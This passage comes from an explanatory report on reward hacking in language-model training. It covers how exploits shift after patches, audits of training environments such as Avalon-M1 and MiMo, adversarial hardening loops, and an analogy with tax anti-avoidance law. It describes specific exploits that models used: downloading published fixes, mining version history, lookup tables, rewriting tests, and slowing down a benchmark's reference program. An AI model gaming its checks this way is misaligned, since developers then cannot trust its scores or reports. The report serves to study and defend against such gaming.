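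That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the model that started from scratch had no previous reinforcement learning on these tasks. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the complete tests from the beginning and then moved to the flawed grader. Still, the steady recognition score suggests that honest training suppressed the cheating without removing the ability behind it. The score can fall, since it dropped to about 0.15 within 70 steps in a copy that received random rewards.

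After a late patch, a model may therefore still quickly exploit the next environment with the same flaw. Patching before an exploit spreads might avoid this, but Beigi and colleagues changed the grader only after hacking was common. Their results suggest that a team could detect displacement early by asking the model to explain the unblocked exploits after each patch. In the three partly blocked copies, the model's explanations of the unblocked family improved 12 to 17 steps before it used that family more.

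The model in the experiment was already cheating, and it switched between exploits that the designers already knew about. A model might take much longer to find an unknown exploit. Ability also matters. In the same environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a hack rate of 8%, compared with 48% for one with 7 billion.

### Seventy-two regulations and a patch for every exploit

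In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tracked how cheating moved from one exploit to another through a much longer series of patches. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

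The model reads the regulation and a description of how outcomes earn points, then writes six strategies for scoring well. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator, translating each strategy into actions, working out their consequences and awarding the points. When a strategy succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system writes a patch in plain English and adds it to the rules. From then on, a strategy that violates the patch earns no reward.

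In ten iterations on the real regulations, the model's strategies matched 61.25% of the amendments that regulators had made, and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. In the drug patent setting, the patches also came in an order similar to that of the real reforms. The first patch closed a loophole that a 2003 US law had closed, and the next ones restricted payments to delay generic drugs, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled reforms that Congress has considered but not passed.

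The 61.25% is less impressive given that sixty strategies from the untrained model, with no patches, matched 53.75% of the amendments. Many of these loopholes are publicly documented, so the model may already have had information about them. For studying displacement, it is more useful to compare the two models when both saw patches. The untrained model matched only 42.81% when it saw the growing list of patches, compared with 61.25% for the model that trained against the same kind of list. Patches seem to have narrowed the untrained model's search, and training more than made up for this. In the invented worlds, however, the trained model did worse than the untrained one without patches.

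Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the real settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches in place at the end | Iteration with the best score | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

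New loopholes accumulated throughout, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the process doesn't settle down. The other columns are more encouraging for patching. In three settings the best score came within the first 12 iterations, and in four the pass rate had fallen to zero by the end. The cheating moved to strategies that earned less. If honest work had offered a steady reward in these settings, training might have shifted toward it at that point.

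Many of the patches addressed an exploit's wording, not its mechanism. Later strategies often kept the same mechanism but described it in language that fit the patches better. Similarly, if a patch banned the number 366 from the date agent's code, the agent could write 365 + 1. In settings like these, a growing list of patches can make a few underlying loopholes look like many separate ones.

Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model eventually found roughly the same share of historical loopholes. This makes sense if the model can find strategies that avoid the penalised outcome, because increasing a penalty doesn't affect strategies that never trigger it.

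When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It recognised those with explicit legal or ethical language fairly reliably, but often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or on how several institutions interact. If blocking exploits shifts cheating towards strategies that sound more compliant, this kind of review may become less useful as patches accumulate.

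All of these results depend on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acting in place of a regulator. It read and scored the strategies, wrote the patches, and decided which strategies matched real amendments. Human reviewers agreed with its matching decisions in 93 of 100 cases. Where it had recorded an action, they accepted about 86% of its readings of the strategies, so the reward contains a fair amount of error.

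The model might also have learned to write strategies that the simulator scores highly instead of finding real loopholes. To check this, Liu and colleagues asked the model to predict which of two strategies the simulator would score higher, and it was right only 53.7% of the time. This is limited evidence against that possibility, because training can change what a model writes without teaching it to predict scores. The reward formula also gave extra credit for beating the previous best score, so it encouraged the model to search for new strategies more than an ordinary grader would.

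SocioHack's patches are written as sentences, and a language model decides whether a strategy violates them. A mechanical check, such as making a file read-only, doesn't depend on interpretation. The results may therefore apply more to written prohibitions, including the instructions in a judge prompt, than to mechanical checks.

### When displacement ends

Blocking an exploit stops the cheating if the model can't find another. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives some idea of how common exploits are. In its attacks on coding benchmarks, a model tries to write wrong solutions that pass the tests. One-shot attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The attacks failed on most tasks, but a model in training gets many more attempts at each one. To repair a task, a model writes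 new tests, and each test counts only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent built solely to find exploits in the model's training environments. It found many that the developers hadn't seen during training and that their existing clean-up measures didn't cover. The developers kept repairing the environments until the agent could no longer exploit any of them. This gives a team a practical stopping point, but it covers only exploits that the agent can find. A model that becomes more capable during training may find others.

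Displacement can also end while exploits remain, if honest work earns more reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models write access to the function that tested their solutions to programming problems. Both models first rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones, so the tampering earned little reward. After about 10 steps they turned to honest solving, and after about 25 steps they went back to tampering, this time with tests that checked nothing. The first exploit failed by accident, not because anyone had patched it, but training receives the same signal in either case.

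Wu and Tang suspected that the models had gone back to cheating because they solved so few problems honestly. When the researchers switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which had a lower success rate, did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering. Besides writing patches, a team can therefore reduce displacement by choosing tasks that the model has a reasonable chance of solving. This is harder when training is meant to teach the model tasks it can't yet manage.

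The third way to end displacement is to repair the flaw that several exploits share. Beigi and colleagues did this by switching to the complete tests, but a team with complete tests would normally use them from the start.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried using feedback to correct a flawed reward. They train a policy on the flawed reward and collect judgements on whether it behaves better or worse than a reference policy. They learn a correction to the reward from these comparisons, then train again and repeat. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps that the original reward overvalued. The method doesn't require a complete definition of success, and the people making the comparisons don't have to describe the exploit or guess the next one.

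The method produced a final policy that did better than the reference policy in four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once another round of repair no longer changes the trained policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues because it rules out a reversal only between those two policies. The proof also requires error-free comparisons of every pair of runs the two policies could produce.

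None of the four tasks involved a language model, and a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, with some random error added. The repair also did not last in the insulin task, where performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair process.

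## What happened when a large training run was patched exploit by exploit?

Avalon-M1 is a 120-billion-parameter language model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. Training ran for 200 steps across 147 environments, which ranged from financial trading to rebuilding well-known software in another programming language. An appendix to the paper *Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, describes how the developers found exploits during the run and what the model did after those exploits were blocked.

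### Audits every one to three days

The developers audited the environments before the run and every one to three days during it. Each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts. They extracted every tool result and error from each rollout, along with the reason it ended, and ran several kinds of check on these records.

Some checks tested conditions that every rollout should meet, such as having only one final result. Others counted rollouts lost to crashes. The developers also searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites, and studied the scores. If many rollouts end on exactly the same score, the model has probably found an answer that earns that score without any real work. For the three highest-scoring rollouts in each environment, the developers rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did. Unlike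 searching for suspicious commands, starting from the highest scores doesn't require anyone to guess the exploit first.

By the end of the run, the developers had merged 305 fixes. Their table of problems includes six kinds of reward hacking:

| Problem | Typical example | Usual fix | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback or error messages contain the answer | Return only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
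| Constant-answer floor | Answering "error" every time earns much of the score | Correct the score for chance | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing tool | Check the source and the build | 15 |
| Recoverable solution | The fix is in the version history or online | Rewrite the history, restrict the network | 14 |
| Badly designed reward | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | Reward only the final result | 11 |
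| Lookup table | The program stores outputs for known inputs | Use altered or new test cases | 2 |

An environment can appear in several rows. Leaks were the most common problem and among the easiest to fix. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests and which of them had passed.

The full table also lists ordinary faults. The developers fixed crashes and similar failures in 49 environments, and wrong marking or broken tasks in 34. The 305 fixes are therefore a poor estimate of k, the number of exploits a team has to block. The developers did audits before the run but still first found many of the problem types in rollouts, so searching beforehand wasn't enough.

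### From version history to the network

Several coding environments exposed the solution through git, the version-control system. SWE-smith inserted each bug as an uncommitted change, so one command displayed the bug and another undid it. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE copied the project's full history, including the later fix. The developers rebuilt each repository so that the model could not reach anything after the task's starting point.

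In one audit after this repair, 24 of 66 OpenSWE rollouts fetched the project or its published fix from GitHub instead. Those rollouts averaged a score of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05, so the downloads were behind about 87% of all the reward in the sample. The two groups may have faced tasks of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of downloading. But honest work earned so little reward that one would expect the model to switch to another exploit when one was closed. In SWE-rebench V2, network downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

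The developers couldn't always switch off the network, because setting up a task required downloading the project and the packages it needed. They built a filter outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. The filter checks the address and type of each request and refuses any that no rule allows. Its rules tighten after setup, before the agent's first command.

Even the permitted sites could leak the answer. For tasks in the programming language Go, the public package server would supply any later version of the project, either under its own name or as a copy under another owner's name. The developers had to block the project and its copies by name before allowing the rest of the server. Blocking sites by default covers those nobody has thought of, but permitting a site safely still depends on someone knowing where on it the answer is.

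A similar sequence took place in an environment where the task was to write a C compiler. Agents could see the test programs and run gcc, an existing compiler that the environment needed for other steps, so they could store gcc's results for those programs in a table. As a defence, the environment already tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, and it matched all 518 altered programs. This submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

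The developers then made deeper changes, such as writing constants differently and adding redundant brackets, and the table's failure rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. They think the complete fix is to generate new programs for every build, since an agent can't store answers to programs that don't exist yet.

### "Close the property, not the symptom"

Based on both cases, the developers recommend, in this report's terms, replacing patches with property checks. Their handling of software built "from scratch" shows how much work that can take.

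The first exploit found was in a version of Redis, a database server, supposedly written in Rust. Its main program started a Python server. The grader was meant to run submissions in a restricted environment that would prevent this, but the restriction had never worked, and the grader had silently run the program without it. Another agent's C compiler produced programs that called gcc, an existing compiler. A third agent, asked to rebuild git in Python, passed some of the work to an existing file-comparison tool.

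The developers defined "from scratch" as a condition on the source code and how it is built, instead of patching by deleting Python, gcc and the comparison tool one by one. For Rust, the build rejects "unsafe" code, which can bypass the language's protections, and any program that imports functions for starting other programs. The build also allows only approved libraries and runs offline with tools that the environment has checked for tampering. The ban on unsafe code supports the other rules, because such code could start another program without importing anything the checks would detect.

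The agent controlled almost everything inside its sandbox, so the developers compared important files from outside. An agent can reset a file's modification date, but it can't reset a separate record of when the file last changed unless it has permission to alter the system clock. An agent could in principle hide its changes by replacing several inspection tools together, but the developers had not seen this in any rollout.

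They closed another class of exploits by changing how the score was calculated. In a graphics environment, failure was the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. A driver that always reported failure on those cases helped produce scores of 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. In an environment for running WebAssembly, a low-level program format, 53 of 225 rollouts ended with exactly the score a program gets by printing "error" every time.

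One cryptography environment tested whether a program accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones. It based the score on a × r, where a is the share of valid inputs accepted and r is the share of invalid inputs rejected. A program that rejects everything gets 0 × 1 = 0, as it should, but one that decides by coin toss gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers calculated that such guessing would have scored about eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

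One of their replacements was a statistic called Youden's J:

J = a + r − 1.

A perfect program scores 1. A program that ignores the input and accepts with probability p has, on average, a = p and r = 1 − p, so J = 0 for any p. This one formula therefore removes the reward for every constant answer and blind guess. The developers also added tests to confirm that trivial submissions, such as empty output, score about zero.

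### What a search that finds nothing proves

Xiaomi's developers did more of their searching for exploits before training. For *MiMo-V2.6*, published in October 2026, they deleted later versions of the code from the version history, cleared build logs and caches that might contain the solution, and restricted network access. They also started an exploit-finding agent from examples in early experiments and ran it until it found nothing more. In one example, the model had installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to fix and read the answer there.

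The developers kept auditing during training because they expected the model to find shortcuts that the agent had missed. Their ceiling for confirmed hacks was 2% of the roughly 25,000 rollouts in each step, which still allowed up to about 500 hacks per step.

A search that finds nothing shows only that one attacker failed in a limited number of attempts. By the earlier formula for rare exploits, if each attempt has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, twenty attempts would miss it 36% of the time. The model in training may also become better at finding exploits than the agent that searched for them.

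Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested how well such a search protects against a stronger attacker. In their loop, one model attacks a grader, a second patches each exploit, and an honest attempt at the task confirms that the grader still accepts legitimate work. The loop stops after three failed attacks in a row or ten rounds. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to attack and patch, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the patched grader.

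On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast GPU code, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, it fell only from 39% to 17%. When the researchers told the attacker about published exploits, it still succeeded on Terminal Bench 39% of the time, down from 50%. The KernelBench tasks share a single grader, so a patch found on one task can protect them all, while Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests and share much less.

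Whether an attacker finds an exploit can also depend on whether it can read the grader's code. KernelBench measures speed by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker found this exploit in 49 attempts without access to the code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later loop that gives the attacker the grader's code throughout, but this loop too can stop when the attacker fails or the budget runs out.

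*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first published in June 2026, shows how much the number of loopholes found depends on the attacker. The attacking models had to write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Each of those three runs succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks, but together they covered 35, so each missed at least six that another run found. Both models had seen part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%, which is closer to what a model in training could do.

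Even a long search can miss simple flaws. In the same audit, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to fool any of 61 scientific graders. Another test in the audit used no attacker. It corrupted correct outputs in known ways, and five of 40 graders still accepted them. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted results even when other values were replaced by "not a number". The agent had attacked four of these five graders without success.

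Avalon-M1's developers later used Xiaomi's public environments and found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks had the solution on the main branch of their version history. A team adopting someone else's environments should therefore search them again. Xiaomi's own search may not have missed these solutions, because the public copies may differ from those used in training.

### What patching can achieve

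Removing a few leaks can still make a large difference. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early training run at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which the model copied leftover reference code. In one coding environment, it did so in 12.33% of rollouts, but those rollouts made up 42.84% of the ones that earned a positive reward. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

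The clearest experiment on hardening, as developers call such repairs, comes from Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version, grading scripts and related data sat alongside the agent's files, as in many public benchmarks. Thaman then tested four protections, separately and together:

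| Protection | Rollouts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict input checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the protections and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could easily be chance. If each protection removed the same fraction of exploits whether or not the others were in place, the exploit rate with all four would be about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, so the protections seem to complement each other.

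In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps, whereas the honest route took about eight. When Thaman blocked this exploit by removing the file, the same agent solved the task properly.

The legitimate solutions to those tasks were short. Thaman also tested harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. For o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. None of the models trained in the environments with the added protections, so they had no chance to learn a replacement exploit. The experiment also used fixed rules to identify exploits, which might miss a new kind. The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is good evidence that these protections stop the exploits current models use, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a long training run.

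### What a verified repair costs

Attempted repairs often don't work. In the audit of code training sets, a language model wrote new tests for 11 tasks that the audit had selected for repair. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix, so they would have penalized honest work. In a run without a check for this problem, a judge model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

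The results were much better when every new test had to accept the correct fix and reject the wrong one. The audit applied this requirement to another coding model's training data. In a first sample of 873 rollouts that had passed their tests, reviewing models judged 6.9% to contain wrong fixes. A wider search brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, and new tests now reject 290 of them. Writing such a test is easier than repairing a whole task, because each test only has to reject one known wrong fix.

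The model calls were cheap. Those for the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36, and comparing the first sample of training rollouts with the correct fixes cost $45.88, or about five cents per rollout. A later audit of 384 rollouts from a different dataset cost $2.51.

Engineers' time costs far more. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. At the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier example, their work cost $60,600. The one-shot attacks that succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks were made after these repairs and removals.

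### Conditions that a program can't test

For some exploits, nobody has found a condition that separates cheating from honest work. Avalon-M1's rules for Rust can detect a call to another program, but they wouldn't necessarily detect library code pasted into the submission under a new name. One agent did this in Go with a library for formatting text. A compiler can't easily distinguish the copied code from code the agent wrote.

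Restricting access to files or the network also can't remove what a model remembers from its original training data. In a cricket-betting environment, Avalon-M1 won 61.8% of its bets, when well-calibrated odds implied 57.5%, and the developers thought it might remember some of the results. In an insurance environment, they could at least alter the historical storms so that the model couldn't recognise the season.

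Sometimes the designer has to decide what counts as correct before any check is possible. One of the five loose scientific graders accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. Legitimate methods for making such maps also introduce errors, so a specialist has to decide how much error to allow. Xiaomi's developers faced a broader version of this problem when tests alone determined the reward. Their model increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation so that its code would pass. The developers added a model that compares the quality of solutions, since "good engineering" is hard to reduce to a test.

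Property checks also produce false positives. While hardening KernelBench, Zhong, Segal and colleagues used a reference solution to check that patches didn't block honest work. The reference didn't use one common way of compiling graphics code, so no one noticed at the time that the patching model had blocked that method. In Avalon-M1, 23 environments needed fixes for blocked honest work or hidden results.

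Avalon-M1's developers measure a new check on real rollouts before letting it block anything, and they repeat the check on later calls so that one mistaken result doesn't become permanent. They worry more about a false zero than a crash, because they can retry or discard a crashed rollout, but training treats a false zero as a real failure.

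## Why did tax law add general standards to its specific rules?

Mechanical checks cannot test some conditions that matter in tax law, such as why a company signed a contract. Two companies can sign identical contracts, one because it needs the deal and the other only for the tax result. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada therefore kept their specific rules and added a general standard that courts can apply to cases the rules miss.

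### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary planning

Tax evasion is the crime of hiding facts from the tax authority, for example by leaving income off a tax return. People who avoid tax instead report the facts truthfully and claim that they owe little under the law. The avoidance arrangements that worry tax authorities satisfy the text of the law but defeat its purpose.

Most tax planning is behaviour the legislature wanted, such as a worker paying into a pension to get the deduction. Jellum (2015), in *Dodging the Taxman*, notes that Congress regularly lets people pay less tax to encourage particular behaviour.

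Avoidance and evasion can occur in the same scheme. The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000) describes promoters who advised customers to offset a real gain with an artificial loss inside a trust, so that their personal tax returns showed only a small net figure. Claiming the loss was avoidance, but the IRS warned that wilfully concealing the gain could be a crime.

### A $15 million loss on a $150,002 bet

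In March 1999 the three Ervin brothers sold their cable television businesses, each gaining about $13.5 million. At the 20% federal rate on long-term gains, each would have owed about $2.7 million. They instead bought a type of tax shelter known as Son of BOSS, which Judge Williams (2007) describes in *Jade Trading, LLC v. United States*.

The shelter depended on *basis*, which is roughly what the tax system treats an owner as having paid for something. When the owner sells, the taxable gain or loss is the sale price minus the basis. For a share in a partnership, a simplified version of the calculation is

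basis = value contributed − liabilities the partnership takes over from the partner.

Each brother's own company paid the insurer AIG $15,000,020 for a call option on the euro, which is a right to buy euros at a fixed price. At the same time, the company sold AIG a largely offsetting option for $14,850,018, so AIG collected only the difference of $150,002.

Each company then put both options and $75,000 into a partnership called Jade Trading. By selling its option, the company had promised to deliver euros if AIG asked for them, and the partnership took over that promise. If the promise counts as a liability, the options add $150,002 to the basis. The brothers left the promise out and claimed the full $15,000,020. When each company left the partnership, it received its modest share at market value but kept the inflated basis, so it claimed a loss of almost $15 million, enough to cancel the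 brother's gain.

The legal support for leaving the promise out was *Helmer v. Commissioner*, a 1975 Tax Court case. The court held that an obligation under an option isn't a liability for this calculation, because nobody knows whether the holder will use the option. The IRS won that case, since the partners in *Helmer* wanted the obligation to count so that it would raise their basis. In the Ervins' deal the same holding worked against the government, and Williams accepted that the precedent at the time allowed the brothers to ignore the sold option.

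She rejected the loss anyway because the deal lacked economic substance. Each company had paid $934,100 in fees and could make at most about $140,000 on the options, however high the euro climbed. The best possible outcome was therefore a loss of about $794,000 before tax. Putting the options into a partnership added cost and did not improve the investment, but the tax result depended on it. The accounting firm BDO Seidman sold the product through a division it called "Tax $ells". Its sales manual described such products as relying on "anomalies in the tax law" and set a typical fee of 8% of the gain to be sheltered.

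### The specific fix

Son of BOSS is named after BOSS, a shelter that produced similar artificial losses on company shares. Some planners had Son of BOSS ready before the IRS acted against BOSS in December 1999. BDO had added the Ervins' version to its manual four months earlier, in August. Tax Notes (2000) reported the IRS's attack on Son of BOSS, which used partnerships, in August 2000. For the Ervins' version, the dates don't support what the name suggests, that planners moved to partnerships once the IRS had blocked the use of shares.

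There were also several ways to build the partnership version. The IRS describes one in which a taxpayer borrows $3,000 under a loan with a stated principal of $2,000 and an inflated interest rate to make up the difference. He puts the $3,000 into a partnership, which takes over the loan. He then subtracts only the stated $2,000 from his contribution and claims a basis of $1,000, although he has spent almost nothing. Other planners used short sales, in which someone sells borrowed securities and must return identical ones later. A 1995 ruling already treated that obligation as a liability, so for tax purposes a short sale was a worse choice than an option that created a similar obligation.

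The specific fix was a new regulation in June 2003. The IRS Office of Chief Counsel's *Son of Boss Tax Shelter* (2003) explains how government lawyers should use it. The regulation counted any fixed or contingent obligation to make a payment as a liability and reduced the partner's basis accordingly, but not below the value of the partner's share. With the Ervins' figures, the basis would fall from $15,075,020 to $225,002, the amount each company had put in. The regulation applied retroactively to obligations that partnerships had taken over since October 1999.

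The regulation exempted transfers of a whole business together with its liabilities, because an ordinary business that becomes part of a partnership may bring contingent obligations with it. The law it borrowed from had another exception, for people who transfer substantially all the assets connected with a liability. That exception might have allowed the shelter again, since the bought and sold options go into the partnership together, so the regulation removed it for Son of BOSS deals.

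The Chief Counsel's office also gave its lawyers other arguments, including a general standard for partnerships that the Treasury had issued in 1994. Under that standard, the IRS can recast a deal if a principal purpose of using a partnership is to cut the partners' tax substantially in a way that conflicts with the intent of partnership tax law. For example, the IRS can ignore the partnership or reduce the partners' basis to what they actually invested. The standard would cover the options, the loan and the short sale without a separate definition for each.

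### Weisbach's case for a standard

The legal scholar David Weisbach set out the theory behind such standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He starts from the fact that tax rules must cover every transaction, because everyone has to put some number on the tax return. A rule written for common deals therefore also determines the result for unusual ones, and some of those results will be wrong.

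In other fields, a rule that gets an unusual case wrong does little damage because the case seldom arises. But tax planners look for these errors and build deals around them, so transactions that nobody otherwise had a reason to enter into become popular. The holding in *Helmer* settled a dispute about a small group of partners, but by 2000 the IRS was warning taxpayers nationwide about shelters that used it.

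A legislature that relies on rules alone therefore has to write rules that correctly tax every transaction anyone might construct, including those with no purpose except tax. Each refinement creates a new boundary, where planners can look for more transactions that the rules tax incorrectly. Weisbach concludes that tax rules become endlessly complex if they have to cover all these transactions without a general standard.

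With a general standard, the legislature can stop adding specific rules sooner. It writes fairly simple rules for ordinary deals and lets courts deny the tax benefit to anyone who builds a deal to exploit a gap. Planners who expect to lose in court have little reason to build such deals, so these deals stay rare. Ordinary taxpayers keep using the simple rules and never encounter the standard.

Kaplow's argument about frequency mostly treats how often each kind of case arises as fixed. Weisbach thinks it depends on what the legislature writes. Much of the general standard's value comes from deterring deals, which is hard to observe because those deals never happen.

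By this argument, drafters could keep their rules simple, but they may still write detailed ones. The Treasury wrote its detailed regulation on contingent obligations nine years after it issued the general standard for partnerships. Officials may want both a standard and a detailed definition, because a definition is quicker to apply to hundreds of similar cases.

### Levmore's reply

Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, finds the argument largely convincing. He sums up the danger: "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so." But he disagrees about whether anti-abuse standards are unfairly one-sided and wonders how much harm the planners do.

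Only the government can use these standards. If a company buys back shares from its owners, the IRS may argue that the payment was really a dividend. If the company pays a dividend, the owners can't normally argue that it was really a buyback. Levmore reads Weisbach as hinting that this is suspicious, but he finds it unremarkable himself. An airline can give away the seat of a passenger who reaches the gate too late, yet it owes the passenger nothing when the plane is late. Few passengers would pay extra for a contract that compensated them for delays, and Levmore thinks few taxpayers would accept higher tax rates in return for a right to reinterpret their own deals.

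On the second point, Levmore suggests experimenting with what he calls a double blind rule. Planners have an advantage because they can read the government's rules before they act, so the government would write a rule but keep part of it secret until the end of the year. For example, it might announce a lower tax rate on assets held longer than a fixed period, and reveal only that the period is between three months and five years. Someone who holds an asset for five years is sure to get the lower rate, while someone who sells after four months risks missing it. The government can't tailor the rule to what people did, since it had to write the rule first. Held-out tests for coding agents work in much the same way.

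He then raises the challenge that if people prefer public rules to secret ones, despite all the tax planning that public rules allow, perhaps the planning is "annoying but not terribly inefficient".

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A secret holding period burdens everyone who owns an asset, while an anti-abuse standard, if courts apply it narrowly, affects only people who design deals around tax. Someone could sensibly reject secret holding periods and still think shelters waste a great deal of money. But Levmore is right that Weisbach's argument needs an estimate of the waste.

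### How strong should the standard be?

In *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), Weisbach argues that the strength of anti-avoidance law should depend on its effects on efficiency. He treats a stronger standard like any other change that widens what the government taxes.

A government that needs more revenue can raise tax rates or tighten its anti-avoidance standard. Higher rates discourage work and investment and make shelters more attractive. A tighter standard costs money to enforce, and some people will drop useful deals because they fear a court might mistake those deals for tax avoidance. The government should keep tightening the standard as long as an extra dollar raised that way does less damage than one raised by other means.

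The Ervin brothers together paid $2.8 million in fees for a shelter that would keep about $8 million from the Treasury, or roughly 35 cents for every dollar of tax. The skilled work behind those fees produced nothing else of value. If a stronger standard had led the brothers to simply pay their tax, that effort could have gone to other uses. If it had sent them to another adviser with a more elaborate shelter at a higher fee, more effort could have been wasted. The best strength for a standard therefore depends on how taxpayers respond to it, and patching a grader involves the same uncertainty.

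### The American standard

The American standard began with Evelyn Gregory, who owned a company that held valuable shares. In 1928 she wanted to sell the shares, but she would have owed tax on a dividend if the company had given them to her directly. Instead, she created a new company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within a week so that the shares came to her. The law at the time exempted transfers made as part of a corporate "reorganization", and her steps met the definition.

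In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court refused Gregory the exemption because the new company never had any business to do. The Court explained that a literal reading would "exalt artifice above reality" (quoted by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, 2010). Over the next 75 years, judges developed several overlapping doctrines from this case. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, courts could use them to deny a tax benefit even when a transaction met the law's literal requirements. Courts disagreed about whether a taxpayer had to show a real economic effect, a purpose other than tax, or both.

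Congress first considered putting the economic substance doctrine into a statute in 1999 and did so in 2010. According to a lawyer quoted in *The Overreaction to Codification*, the Bush administration had resisted because it feared that a written version would limit how courts could use the doctrine. Fixing a standard's wording in a statute also gives tax planners a text to design transactions around.

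*Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes the economic substance doctrine in section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant" must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" for it apart from that tax. If either condition is not met, the transaction lacks economic substance and the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

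A possible profit counts in the taxpayer's favor only if its expected present value before tax is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit, and the calculation must include fees. The Ervins' deal would fail this test because it lost money after fees even in the best case.

The word "relevant" is needed to keep the section from cancelling tax benefits that Congress deliberately created. Suppose Congress offers a tax credit for solar panels that would lose money without it. An investor who buys them for the credit has no substantial purpose apart from tax, so the second condition alone would cancel the credit. But the statute doesn't define relevance. Courts must decide it as if Congress had never passed the section, so they have to rely on the case law.

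Congress added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, rising to 40% if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is no defence, even for someone who relied on a lawyer's opinion.

### The British and Canadian standards

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, applies to "tax arrangements", meaning those where it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. Plenty of harmless tax planning fits that description, so the rule's scope depends mostly on the requirement that the arrangements also be "abusive". They are abusive if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions.

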